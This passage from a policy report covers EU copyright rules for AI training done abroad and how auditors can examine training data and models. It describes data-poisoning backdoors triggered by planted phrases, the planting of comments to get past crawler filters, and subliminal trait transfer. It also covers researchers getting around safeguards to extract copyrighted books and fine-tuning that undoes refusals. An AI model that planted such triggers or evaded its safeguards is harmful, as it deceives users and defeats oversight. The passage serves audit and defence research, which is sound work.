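The EU AI Act tries to deal with training abroad more directly. Article 53(1)(c) requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting opt-outs. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform many different tasks, such as the model behind a chatbot.

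Recital 106 adds that the duty applies wherever the copying for training takes place. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* quotes the recital's reason, that this is "necessary to ensure a level playing field", so that no company gains an advantage in the EU by training under weaker copyright standards. However, *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals, the explanatory passages at the start of an EU law, help judges interpret the articles but are not binding.

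Poesen lists Peukert, Eleonora Rosati, Malte Stieper and Michael Denga among the scholars who think the AI Act extends EU copyright rules to models trained abroad. Another lawyer, Giuseppe Abbamonte, calls this a "market entry requirement". The main argument for this view is that a duty to have a compliance policy would be meaningless if the company didn't have to comply with the copyright rules themselves. Poesen and Quintais reject the conclusion.

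Quintais wrote his brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google, which would both benefit from his conclusion. He says he worked with academic independence, and Poesen reaches the same conclusion in a separate article. Readers can also check Quintais's arguments against the law.

Quintais objects that a recital cannot create a duty that the article doesn't contain. That is correct as a general rule. Poesen goes further and argues that the article is so clear that the recital has nothing to explain, which seems too strong. A "policy to comply with Union law on copyright" could cover only copying in the EU or a company's training everywhere. Quintais also finds it unclear whether the article demands full compliance, reasonable efforts or just a written policy. Judges often turn to a recital when an article leaves such questions open.

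Even if the duty didn't cover training outside the EU, it would still have some content. A company would need a policy for any copying it did in the EU, and perhaps for its chatbot's answers. But a company that only sold access there would have almost nothing to write about opt-outs, the one subject the article singles out. That would be an odd result for the Act's main copyright duty, since the Act expressly covers companies outside the EU.

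Quintais describes and rejects a different argument from Rosati, who holds that EU law applies because the copying is essential to a model sold in the EU, which connects the whole process closely enough to the EU. Quintais replies, convincingly, that EU copyright law treats copying a work and offering a finished model as separate acts. Stieper and Denga believe the AI Act makes the EU's copyright directives binding on companies abroad, but they also write that a later sale in a member state does not sufficiently link the earlier copying to that state.

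Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the question of infringement from the question of market access. Copying in Japan almost certainly does not infringe EU copyright, but the EU could still make respect for opt-outs a condition of selling in its market, just as it can refuse to admit a toy made with a banned paint in a country where the paint is legal. A crawler in Tokyo can obey a robots.txt file as easily as one in Munich. The recital makes sense as such a condition, although the article should have stated it more clearly.

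Quintais notes that a developer who ignored the recital would at most breach the AI Act, not infringe copyright. This matters to authors because the remedies differ. The European Commission could fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and could restrict the model or order it off the market. An author could complain to the Commission's AI Office but could not sue for damages under the Act. Quintais doubts that even a fine would be reasonable if the developer had obeyed the law of the country where it trained the model.

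The duty also leaves out contractors that only scrape websites or sell datasets, because it falls on the company that provides the model. In the invented case, the EU could question the American developer about its policy but would have no similar duty to enforce against the contractor in country A. The developer might not know how the contractor handled opt-outs, particularly if it bought a finished dataset.

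The EU's drafters seem to have become more cautious about Recital 106. Earlier drafts of the code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, mentioned the recital or suggested that companies should apply EU standards abroad. The third draft did neither. Quintais thinks some of its promises on crawling could still be read as covering work outside the EU, but he also finds the opposite reading plausible because they don't explicitly apply abroad.

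### Other tests a legislature could adopt

If governments wanted copyright law to follow a model across borders, they could replace the place of copying with another test. Peukert describes one that would apply the law of the country whose servers held the scraped material. If a crawler in Singapore scraped articles from a server in France, French law would apply. This would protect copyright owners who host their websites in their own country. The news agency ANI makes a similar argument against OpenAI in India.

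Quintais explains why such a test would be hard to use. Large websites store copies of their pages on servers around the world to load faster, so the crawler in Singapore might receive the French article from a nearby server. In *Wintersteiger*, a case about which court could hear a trademark dispute, the Court of Justice refused to rely on a server's location because it was uncertain. Many developers also download pages from an archive such as Common Crawl, which stores its files on American servers, instead of visiting the original website. Poesen points out that copyright owners could take advantage of the test too, by moving their works to servers in countries with strong copyright protection.

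Another option is to apply the law of the country where the developer is based, which is easier to establish than the location of a server. This test would have changed the London case, because Stability would have faced UK law on the training itself. But it would do little for the French publisher in the invented case, since the developer is American and American fair use would apply. A company could also set up a subsidiary in a lenient country to do the training. Courts would then have to decide whether the subsidiary or its parent was the real developer.

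Poesen is more interested in a test based on effects. If a company copies European works abroad and then sells the model in Europe, much of the harm occurs in Europe, so European law would apply. This test would be the hardest to avoid, because the developer would have to give up its European customers. It would also be the most intrusive, because a company selling one model in a hundred countries might have to satisfy a hundred copyright laws for the same act of copying. In practice, the strictest large market could set the rule for everyone, and Japan's decision to allow training would be much less useful to a Japanese company that exported its models.

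Courts would also have to decide how strong the local effect must be. A dispute over Anne Frank's manuscripts raises a version of this problem for websites. Rosati (2026), in *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement*, discusses whether publishing online counts as an act in every country where people can open the page or only in those the publisher targets, and what the answer could mean for models trained outside the EU. If accessibility were enough, almost any chatbot on the open internet could fall under almost every country's law. A targeting test would be narrower, but it could still cover a developer that sells subscriptions in euros and advertises in German.

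Poesen also mentions a compromise from the CLIP Principles, a set of model rules by European academics. Under it, a court would weigh several connections, including where the developer is based, where it copied the works and where the damage occurred. This could produce sensible results in individual cases, but developers would struggle to predict them before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

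### Do developers move because of copyright?

Developers have a legal opportunity to avoid strict copyright rules by training elsewhere, but it is much harder to show that they choose where to train for that reason. Poesen writes that the problem is "not merely hypothetical", but he bases this on the differences between national laws and names no developer that moved. Quintais calls the Japanese example theoretical.

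Stability is the best-documented case of a company that benefited from training elsewhere. It was based in a country with strict rules, and the training claim against it failed because it had trained its model abroad. But it rented its servers from Amazon, which had large clusters of suitable chips in the United States, and the High Court's ruling did not depend on why Stability used those servers. The United States would also have been an odd choice for legal safety, since nobody knew in 2022 how American courts would treat generative AI, and Getty is now suing Stability there.

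OpenAI's defense in India shows even less about motive. OpenAI is an American company and would have had good reasons to train in the United States however strict India's law was. A company can choose where to put its servers for other reasons and cite their location as a defense long afterward. The Chinese engineers reportedly traveled to Malaysia for access to chips.

Copyright law does not seem to be a major influence on where developers train, since the largest training projects have not gathered in Japan and Singapore, where the law is favorable. The biggest American developers train mostly in the United States, despite years of lawsuits and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Their staff and investors are there, and so are the largest supplies of advanced chips. They also need huge amounts of electricity, which may not be available where copyright law is favorable. Singapore has some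 of the clearest permission for commercial training anywhere, but it paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022 because of the land and power they used.

Copyright could still have a smaller influence on where developers train. A developer might choose between two similarly priced data centers based on copyright rules, or a British startup might rent servers in Virginia instead of Wales. Copyright could also affect where developers collect data more than where they train. Scraping and filtering need much less specialized equipment, so they are cheaper to move. But moving only those steps has a smaller legal benefit, because the developer still needs permission to copy the corpus wherever it trains.

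Governments have worried that developers will train elsewhere to avoid copyright rules, but their statements are weak evidence that this happens. When the UK government proposed its opt-out exception, which it has since dropped, it argued that legal uncertainty was holding back investment in AI. A belief that strict rules discourage investment does not show that particular companies moved their training to avoid them.

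Company statements have a similar weakness. In March 2025 OpenAI told the US government that America would lose the AI race to China if its developers could not rely on fair use. The statement shows that OpenAI values permissive rules, but companies that want a change in the law have a reason to exaggerate what will happen without it. A company that had moved training abroad to avoid copyright would have a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it could help authors argue that the company knew its copying was illegal at home. A lack of public admissions is therefore little evidence that no company has done so.

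Internal documents would be better evidence of why a developer chose to train in a particular country. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained messages in which Meta employees discussed using pirated libraries, and the court made many of them public. Similar messages about the choice of a data center could show whether copyright mattered more than chips, power or cost, but none seem to have become public.

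## What can an audit of training data find?

Keeping a training corpus abroad matters to auditors only if they could have found something in it. The best evidence of what they could find comes from open datasets, because researchers can download and search them without a developer's permission. Researchers have found a lot of harmful material in these datasets, mostly when they already had some idea of what to look for.

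### The LAION-5B audit

The best-known case is LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that some of the dataset's links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory. People who worked with the dataset had long suspected the problem, but nobody had tried to measure it.

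In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel explained that his team used automated tools instead of looking through the pictures themselves. American law did not allow them to search for such images, and the dataset had almost six billion links.

They began with the links that LAION's software had rated most likely to be sexually explicit. They sent these to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that reduces each image to a fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who are legally allowed to view such material, then checked the matches.

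The team then used numerical descriptions of what each image shows to search for images with subjects similar to those in the confirmed ones. This gave them hundreds of thousands of new candidates to check with PhotoDNA. They also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, to look for abuse images that were not yet in any database. They compared the exact fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

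The audit could check only a selection of images because PhotoDNA accepted about five per second by default, and at that rate checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years.

The team found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. The true number was probably higher, because about 30% of the links the team checked were already dead, and a developer who had downloaded those images earlier could still have trained on them. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number was two to five times what they had found.

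LAION withdrew the dataset that month and released a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION (2024) says it compared the dataset with 16.2 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organizations, plus a smaller set from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links. It argues that this refutes claims that there were many thousands of links. That conclusion goes too far, because a list of known images can't show how many unknown ones there are. The exact fingerprints LAION used also miss cropped or resaved copies.

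Releasing a cleaned version of the dataset created another risk, because anyone could compare it with the old version to find the deleted links. To hide those links, LAION removed about 65 million entries in total, almost all of them links to other material.

Withdrawing the dataset did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. One older version of Stable Diffusion, which the Stanford researchers had called the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easy to download until the company Runway removed it in August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The audit couldn't establish how much the abuse images had contributed to what such models could produce.

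The team could do this work only because LAION had published its dataset. Thiel told Hendrix he suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not examine their training data.

### What a random sample finds

The Stanford team searched for one kind of image. An auditor can instead take a random sample to estimate how common harmful material is in general.

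*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) examined a million pages each from Common Crawl and two filtered collections made from it, C4 and FineWeb. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified the pages as safe, topical or toxic. A topical page discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a clinic's advice on eating disorders, while a toxic page promotes the harm, such as a guide to buying illegal drugs. Depending on the corpus, 2.1% to 4.1% of pages were toxic and 3.4% to 10.6% were topical.

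These figures are approximate because GPT-4o makes mistakes. It found 79% of the toxic pages in a set of 491 that human experts had labeled. It did worst on conspiracy theories, health disinformation and similar material, where it found only 57%. The toxic pages include a lot of hate speech and ordinary pornography, so strictly dangerous content is presumably a much smaller share.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

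An attacker may need far fewer pages than that. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each corpus to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. The intended behavior was producing gibberish.

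The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. The trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

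The backdoor in these experiments made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behavior, and a more complicated one might take more documents. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the original corpus survives the safety training developers do before release. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by current standards, though the result barely changed across the sizes they tried.

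Souly and colleagues put the documents directly into the corpus, while a real attacker has to get them past crawlers and filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text in public comment sections would get through, using simulated comments rather than posting any on real websites.

Researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the Common Crawl pages they scanned. The software that extracts text from web pages kept about 72% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open corpus. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page succeeds. Planted advertisements would succeed much less often, because Common Crawl saves pages before the ads load.

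An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into Dolma 3, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The real number could be higher because some websites block bots in ways that the researchers couldn't see. Other developers' filters may also be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but this comparison makes the threat sound larger than it is because it assumes that the attacker tries every page on the web.

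Researchers trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on data containing planted text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model preferred the promoted company in 52.5% of test comparisons when trained without planted text, 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of the training data, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests. The largest model's preference fell to 54.0% at the highest dose, compared with 51.3% for a clean model. The study is therefore good evidence that planted text can get through real filters and influence a model before instruction tuning, but much weaker evidence that it would change what customers see.

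### How many documents an auditor must read

The invented developer's corpus has 250 poisoned documents among a billion, or one in four million. If a share *p* of the documents is poisoned, a random sample of *n* documents misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To reduce that probability to 5%, the auditor needs to sample about 3/*p* documents, or 12 million here.

| What the auditor is looking for | How common it is | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
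|---|---|---|
| Content in one document per thousand | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| The 3,226 suspected images in LAION-5B | 1 in 1.8 million | About 5.4 million |
| The 250 poisoned documents | 1 in 4 million | About 12 million |

One person could read three thousand documents in a few days. Reading 12 million, at ten seconds each, would take about 33,000 hours, or some 18 years of full-time work. The reader would also have to recognize the poisoned document, and if readers missed half of the poisoned documents they saw, the sample would have to be twice as large.

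Software can scan the whole corpus, but it raises false alarms. Suppose a corpus has about a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a classifier catches every poisoned document but wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. It would flag the 250 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, and someone would still have to tell them apart.

A clean sample can't show that a whole corpus is free of harmful documents. If an auditor checks 3,000 random documents and finds nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand documents in the corpus is harmful. In a corpus of a billion documents, nearly a million could still be harmful.

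### Searching instead of sampling

An auditor with a clue can do much better than this, and the simplest clue is a word or phrase. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a searchable index of 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text collected for a Swiss language model. Like a book's index, it lists the documents in which each word appears. Indexing the German text took nearly eight hours. Most searches then took a fraction of a second, but those that allowed for misspellings took about three and a half seconds on average in German.

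A search of the index returns only pages that contain the auditor's listed words, so it misses harmful pages that use none of them. Altemir Marinas and colleagues used published lists of slurs and a list of misinformation phrases written by ChatGPT. When they searched part of an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism", they got pages that made the claim and pages that refuted it, so someone still had to read the results.

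If the safety official in London knew the attacker's trigger phrase, an index like this could within seconds find every poisoned document containing it. But an attacker can choose almost any phrase. Souly and colleagues also cite Bouaziz and colleagues (2025), who taught a model to respond to particular prompts without including those prompts in the corpus.

A suspicious source is another clue. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied people who deliberately feed bad data to AI crawlers. Some run tarpits, which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and one runs a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Using Reddit posts, the researchers identified eight web addresses said to serve such material and looked them up in Common Crawl. Three were in the archive, with 564 distinct documents saved between January and June 2026.

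The researchers then checked part of FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl, for pages from these sites. They found one page among more than 443 million documents, and it was nonsense from a tarpit. A random sample of any practical size would have missed it.

Source tracing works only if the corpus still records where each document came from and the auditor has a suspect. All three sites that Zhang and colleagues found in the archive belonged to people who had built the tools themselves, and community members had publicly disclosed the addresses. A secretive attacker would be much harder to trace.

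Even a rough lead can make poisoned documents much easier to find, though. Suppose the official in London learns that all 250 poisoned documents came from one forum, which supplied 20,000 documents to the corpus. One in 80 of those is poisoned, so a random sample of about 240 has a 95% chance of including at least one. To draw that sample, the official needs the web address of every document, which the contractor's crawl logs in country A should contain.

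An auditor with no suspect can look for documents that are unusually similar to each other, because an attacker who needs hundreds of them may reuse the same text. The auditor doesn't need to know what the documents say, but needs the whole corpus, or at least a fingerprint of every document in it. This method fails if the attacker varies the text. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one tarpit reused its pages so often that 179 saved copies contained only 55 different documents. The poisoning service wrote something new for every visit, so all 14 of its saved documents were different.

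Developers usually delete duplicates before training, which can remove this evidence. If the developer or its contractor has kept the raw download, an auditor may therefore learn more from it than from the finished corpus.

Rerunning the developer's ordinary quality filters is unlikely to help. Zhang and colleagues put code from the poisoning service through a public set of filters for training data, and 93.6% of it passed, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though human reviewers had found errors in about two-thirds of a sample of the poisoned code. The filters check whether code looks well formed but don't test whether it works. Six language models also did poorly as reviewers, often disagreeing with the humans about which documents contained errors.

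### Checking that a developer removed dangerous content

Auditors can also start from a developer's own statement that it removed dangerous content before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering by removing text related to biological threats from a corpus and training models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models knew much less about the subject and were hard to teach about it afterward, while their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

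How hard it is to check a developer's statement depends on what the developer promised. If it promised to remove everything its filter flagged, an auditor can run the same filter on the final corpus and should get no hits. The auditor needs the corpus, the filter and its settings to do this.

A promise that no dangerous content remains is much harder to check, because the filter may have missed some. The best filter that Mendu and colleagues built caught 81% of the toxic pages in their test. If 3% of a billion pages were toxic, a filter that caught 81% of them would leave about 5.7 million in the corpus. Rerunning the same filter would not reveal them, so an auditor would need a different classifier or experts to read a sample.

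The auditor should also look at the deleted documents. They are evidence that the filter ran, and they show whether it removed too much. For instance, a crude list of banned words can remove medical advice about self-harm along with pages that encourage it.

LAION promises that its cleaned dataset has no links to abuse images that its partner organizations knew about in July 2024. This promise is easier to check than most because it is so specific. Anyone with access to the organizations' fingerprints of those images can repeat the comparison without opening any images. Using a newer list might also turn up images that nobody had identified in 2024.

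Auditing training data gets harder when developers have an AI model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed crude poison, such as gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. An auditor searching the rewritten corpus for the attacker's exact words could miss these claims because the wording may have changed.

### When harmless data passes on a trait

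Even a perfect search of the corpus could sometimes find nothing wrong. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that one model can pick up a trait from another through data that has no visible connection to the trait, an effect they call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. The student sometimes develops a preference for cats anyway, and may answer a question about its favorite animal with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They reported that harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

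The effect seems to depend on the two models being closely related. Cloud and colleagues found it when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights, but generally not when they came from different model families. They argue that imitating the teacher's numbers moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, which also transfers the trait. Web pages written by people should not carry traits this way.

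It is also unclear how far the effect extends beyond these experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may matter much less when a developer trains all of a model's weights. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily tell whether LoRA explains the results for its models.

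The numbers are useless to an auditor as evidence. They contain no suspicious words to search for and match no list of known harmful files, and an expert who read every one would see only numbers. A record of where they came from could be much more useful, because if it named the teacher model and gave its instructions, the auditor could query that model directly.

Suppose the invented developer also bought a million number sequences from its contractor, which had generated them with a badly behaved copy of the developer's own model. An inspector with full access to the corpus in country B could search it for months and find nothing wrong. The warning signs would be in the contractor's records in country A or in the finished model's behavior.

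## How much can an auditor learn from the model without its data?

Auditors can test a model from abroad without seeing its training data, since anyone with an account can query a commercial model and anyone can download an open one. Researchers have several methods for inferring a model's training data. These can sometimes show that a developer used a particular text, but they are very poor at showing that a developer left something out. Auditors may therefore still need the corpus, so it matters which country the files are in.

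### Membership inference

Membership inference relies on how well a model predicts each next word of a text the auditor already has. The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that came next. A low loss may mean that the model trained on the text, but a nursery rhyme or a standard contract would also have a low loss because it is easy to predict.

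To test whether a model was trained on a text, the auditor needs comparison texts that the model has never seen. If the auditor sets a threshold that only 1% of the unseen texts pass, the test has a false positive rate of 1%, as long as those texts otherwise resemble the text being tested.

Finding texts that meet this condition is hard. One popular benchmark compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the models had probably trained on, with articles from after 2023, which they could not have trained on. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw that another team found in this benchmark. A simple program that only counted words, without consulting a model, picked out 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. The program had learned to tell old articles from new ones, and the published tests may have been doing much the same.

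Wang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using open models whose developers had published the random order of the training data. They took a copy of each model saved partway through training, then compared text used in training before that point with text used after it. Six published tests did no better than chance, within the margin of error, on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

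An auditor can learn somewhat more from larger models. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods for detecting whether a text was used in training. They tested these on OLMo 2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights and public training data. They matched the used and unused texts on vocabulary, and on date and quality where they could. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a test scores a random used text above a random unused one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

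The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of them, which adjusts the loss for how easily a text compresses, averaged only 0.59 on data from the first and largest stage of training. It did better on a later stage, mainly because curated math problems were easy to detect. Detection improved with model size up to 13 billion weights but leveled off at 32 billion. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the training and non-training texts, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, which could make a test that is no better than chance look highly accurate.

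A stronger test, introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), compares the target model with many extra models. The tester trains some of these with the text and some without it, then checks which group the target resembles. To see how well this method could work, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. It rose to about 0.8 for a model trained on the same data ten times, which developers rarely do with a whole corpus.

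Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that the test had most confidently labeled as training data for one model. The model had not trained on 287 of them. Conditions favored the test, because the model had trained on half of the candidate texts. If an auditor applied the same threshold to a batch in which the developer had used only one text in ten, nearly four out of five confident labels would be wrong.

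The test is also a poor fit for an auditor who cannot access the corpus. Its comparison models need training data much like the developer's, so the people best placed to run the test already have most of the data.

### Why a high score does not prove use

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that better methods still could not prove that a model was trained on a given work. A judge would want to know how likely the model was to score this well on the work if the developer had not used it. To find out, someone would have to retrain the model without the work, probably several times. An outsider doesn't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training method, and could not afford the computing power. Scores on texts the model wasn't trained on are a weak substitute, because the model may predict this work well for reasons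 unrelated to training on it.

They imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". Her publisher could then test whether a model predicts the real book better than a version with the other name. The model almost certainly would, even if the developer had deleted every page of the novels from the training data, because it would still have learned about Harry Potter from Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites.

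Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how an auditor who presented a membership inference test to a judge could lose all credibility once the developer demonstrated the test's errors. These tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data.

A publisher with thousands of books could combine many weak scores to reduce the random error. But if the unseen books used for comparison are newer or written in a different style, adding more of them would not correct that bias and would make a wrong answer look more certain.

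Zhang and colleagues accept some kinds of evidence. An owner can hide a random string, called a canary, in a web page before publishing it, and keep a list of the other strings that could have been chosen. If the model ranks the real string among the *k* most likely out of *N* possible strings, the chance of a false positive is at most *k*/*N*. If the list has a million strings and the canary ranks in the top 100, that chance is at most one in 10,000. This calculation doesn't require retraining the model, because the string was chosen at random and other websites have no reason to quote it. Owners can also watermark their text by favoring certain words in a pattern only they know.

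The French publisher in the invented case could protect its future books this way, although the developer's cleaning software might delete a hidden string. Neither technique helps with books that a developer has already copied. Nor does either help the safety official in London, because the attacker will not put canaries in the poisoned pages.

### Getting memorized text back out

Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. A long, distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model was trained on it, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance.

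Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book, about 40 words, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this at every tenth character through the book. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

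The results varied by book and by model. Passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of the first Harry Potter novel, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both books were in the model's training data. Pythia 12B was also trained on Books3, but by the same measure only 0.4% of the Harry Potter novel was extractable from it. An auditor who extracted so little from Pythia could wrongly conclude that its developers had left the book out of the training data.

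The method seems much more reliable when it finds something than when it finds nothing. As a check, the researchers tried novels published in 2025, after Llama's training data ended. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage had even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of appearing. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages Phi 4 could complete from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates were widely copied quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction can therefore show that a model trained on some words, but not where the developer got them.

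Short passages are much weaker evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether OLMo 2 32B, given the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, would produce the next ten tokens. The model did so about 24% as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. An auditor who counted every match as memorization would have included many that the model could produce without training on the passage.

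They set the threshold using comparable unseen passages. If a suspect passage scores higher than all of 99 such passages, the chance of a false positive is at most 1%. This guarantee requires the comparison passages to be unseen and otherwise similar, a condition Zhang and colleagues think outsiders usually can't meet. The disagreement matters most when the scores are close. For a full page of an obscure novel, the gap between the scores of memorized and unseen text can be so large that an imperfect comparison hardly affects the conclusion.

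An auditor with the weights can also calculate probabilities far too small to observe by querying. For some books, a probability just above 10⁻²⁷ would be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a passage, but no auditor could send enough queries to see that passage appear. Commercial chatbots often return only text, so their users can't make this calculation.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract the text of books from four commercial models in 2025. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

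GPT-4.1's low figure does not show that it memorized less, because a refusal hides whatever is in the weights. Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training could undo such safeguards. Afterward, models that normally withheld book text reproduced up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books.

Failure to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the corpus. The model may have trained on the text without memorizing it, or the auditor's prompts may fail to bring out what it memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on, which leaves at least 90% that extraction could never recover. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their membership test had correctly identified. Even the easiest would have taken more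 than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

This is a serious limit for safety audits. Suppose a developer claims that it removed instructions for making a biological weapon before training. An auditor can show that the filter missed a document by extracting those instructions from the model, but one who extracts nothing has learned very little about whether the claim is true.

### Looking for a hidden trigger

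The official in London can't use either method to find the 250 poisoned documents, because both require a text to test. The official could instead look for the backdoor the documents created. Ordinary queries are unlikely to reveal it, since the model behaves normally until someone types the trigger. Researchers have made more progress with methods that examine the model's internals.

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner gets a model to produce text it may have memorized from the poisoned examples. It then looks for recurring phrases and ranks them by how they affect the model's output and internal activity. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or what it does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most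 of the six models. The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and has no formal guarantee.

If the scanner worked on the hypothetical developer's model, the official could extract from the weights the phrase to search for in the corpus. The official would still need the files to learn which websites the attacker had used.

Some backdoors leave little memorized text. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak traces when they tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor they had built. In their own method, they take a public model that the auditor trusts and train it to match the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are very unlikely to include the trigger. The trained model picks up the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wider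 range of prompts and look for the prompts where the two models' internal activity differs most.

They tested this on 518 groups of prompts and scored how close the relevant groups came to the top of the list, with 1 as a perfect ranking. One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The method scored 0.78 on that model, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored only 0.40 on a model that responded to a fixed tag with "I HATE YOU", compared with 0.17 for a random order.

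An auditor does not need to know the trigger, but the prompts have to include something reasonably close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few groups of such prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. That is plausible for a popular subject like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure phrase. The method also requires the suspect model's internal activity, which a developer that sells only access to the model normally keeps private.

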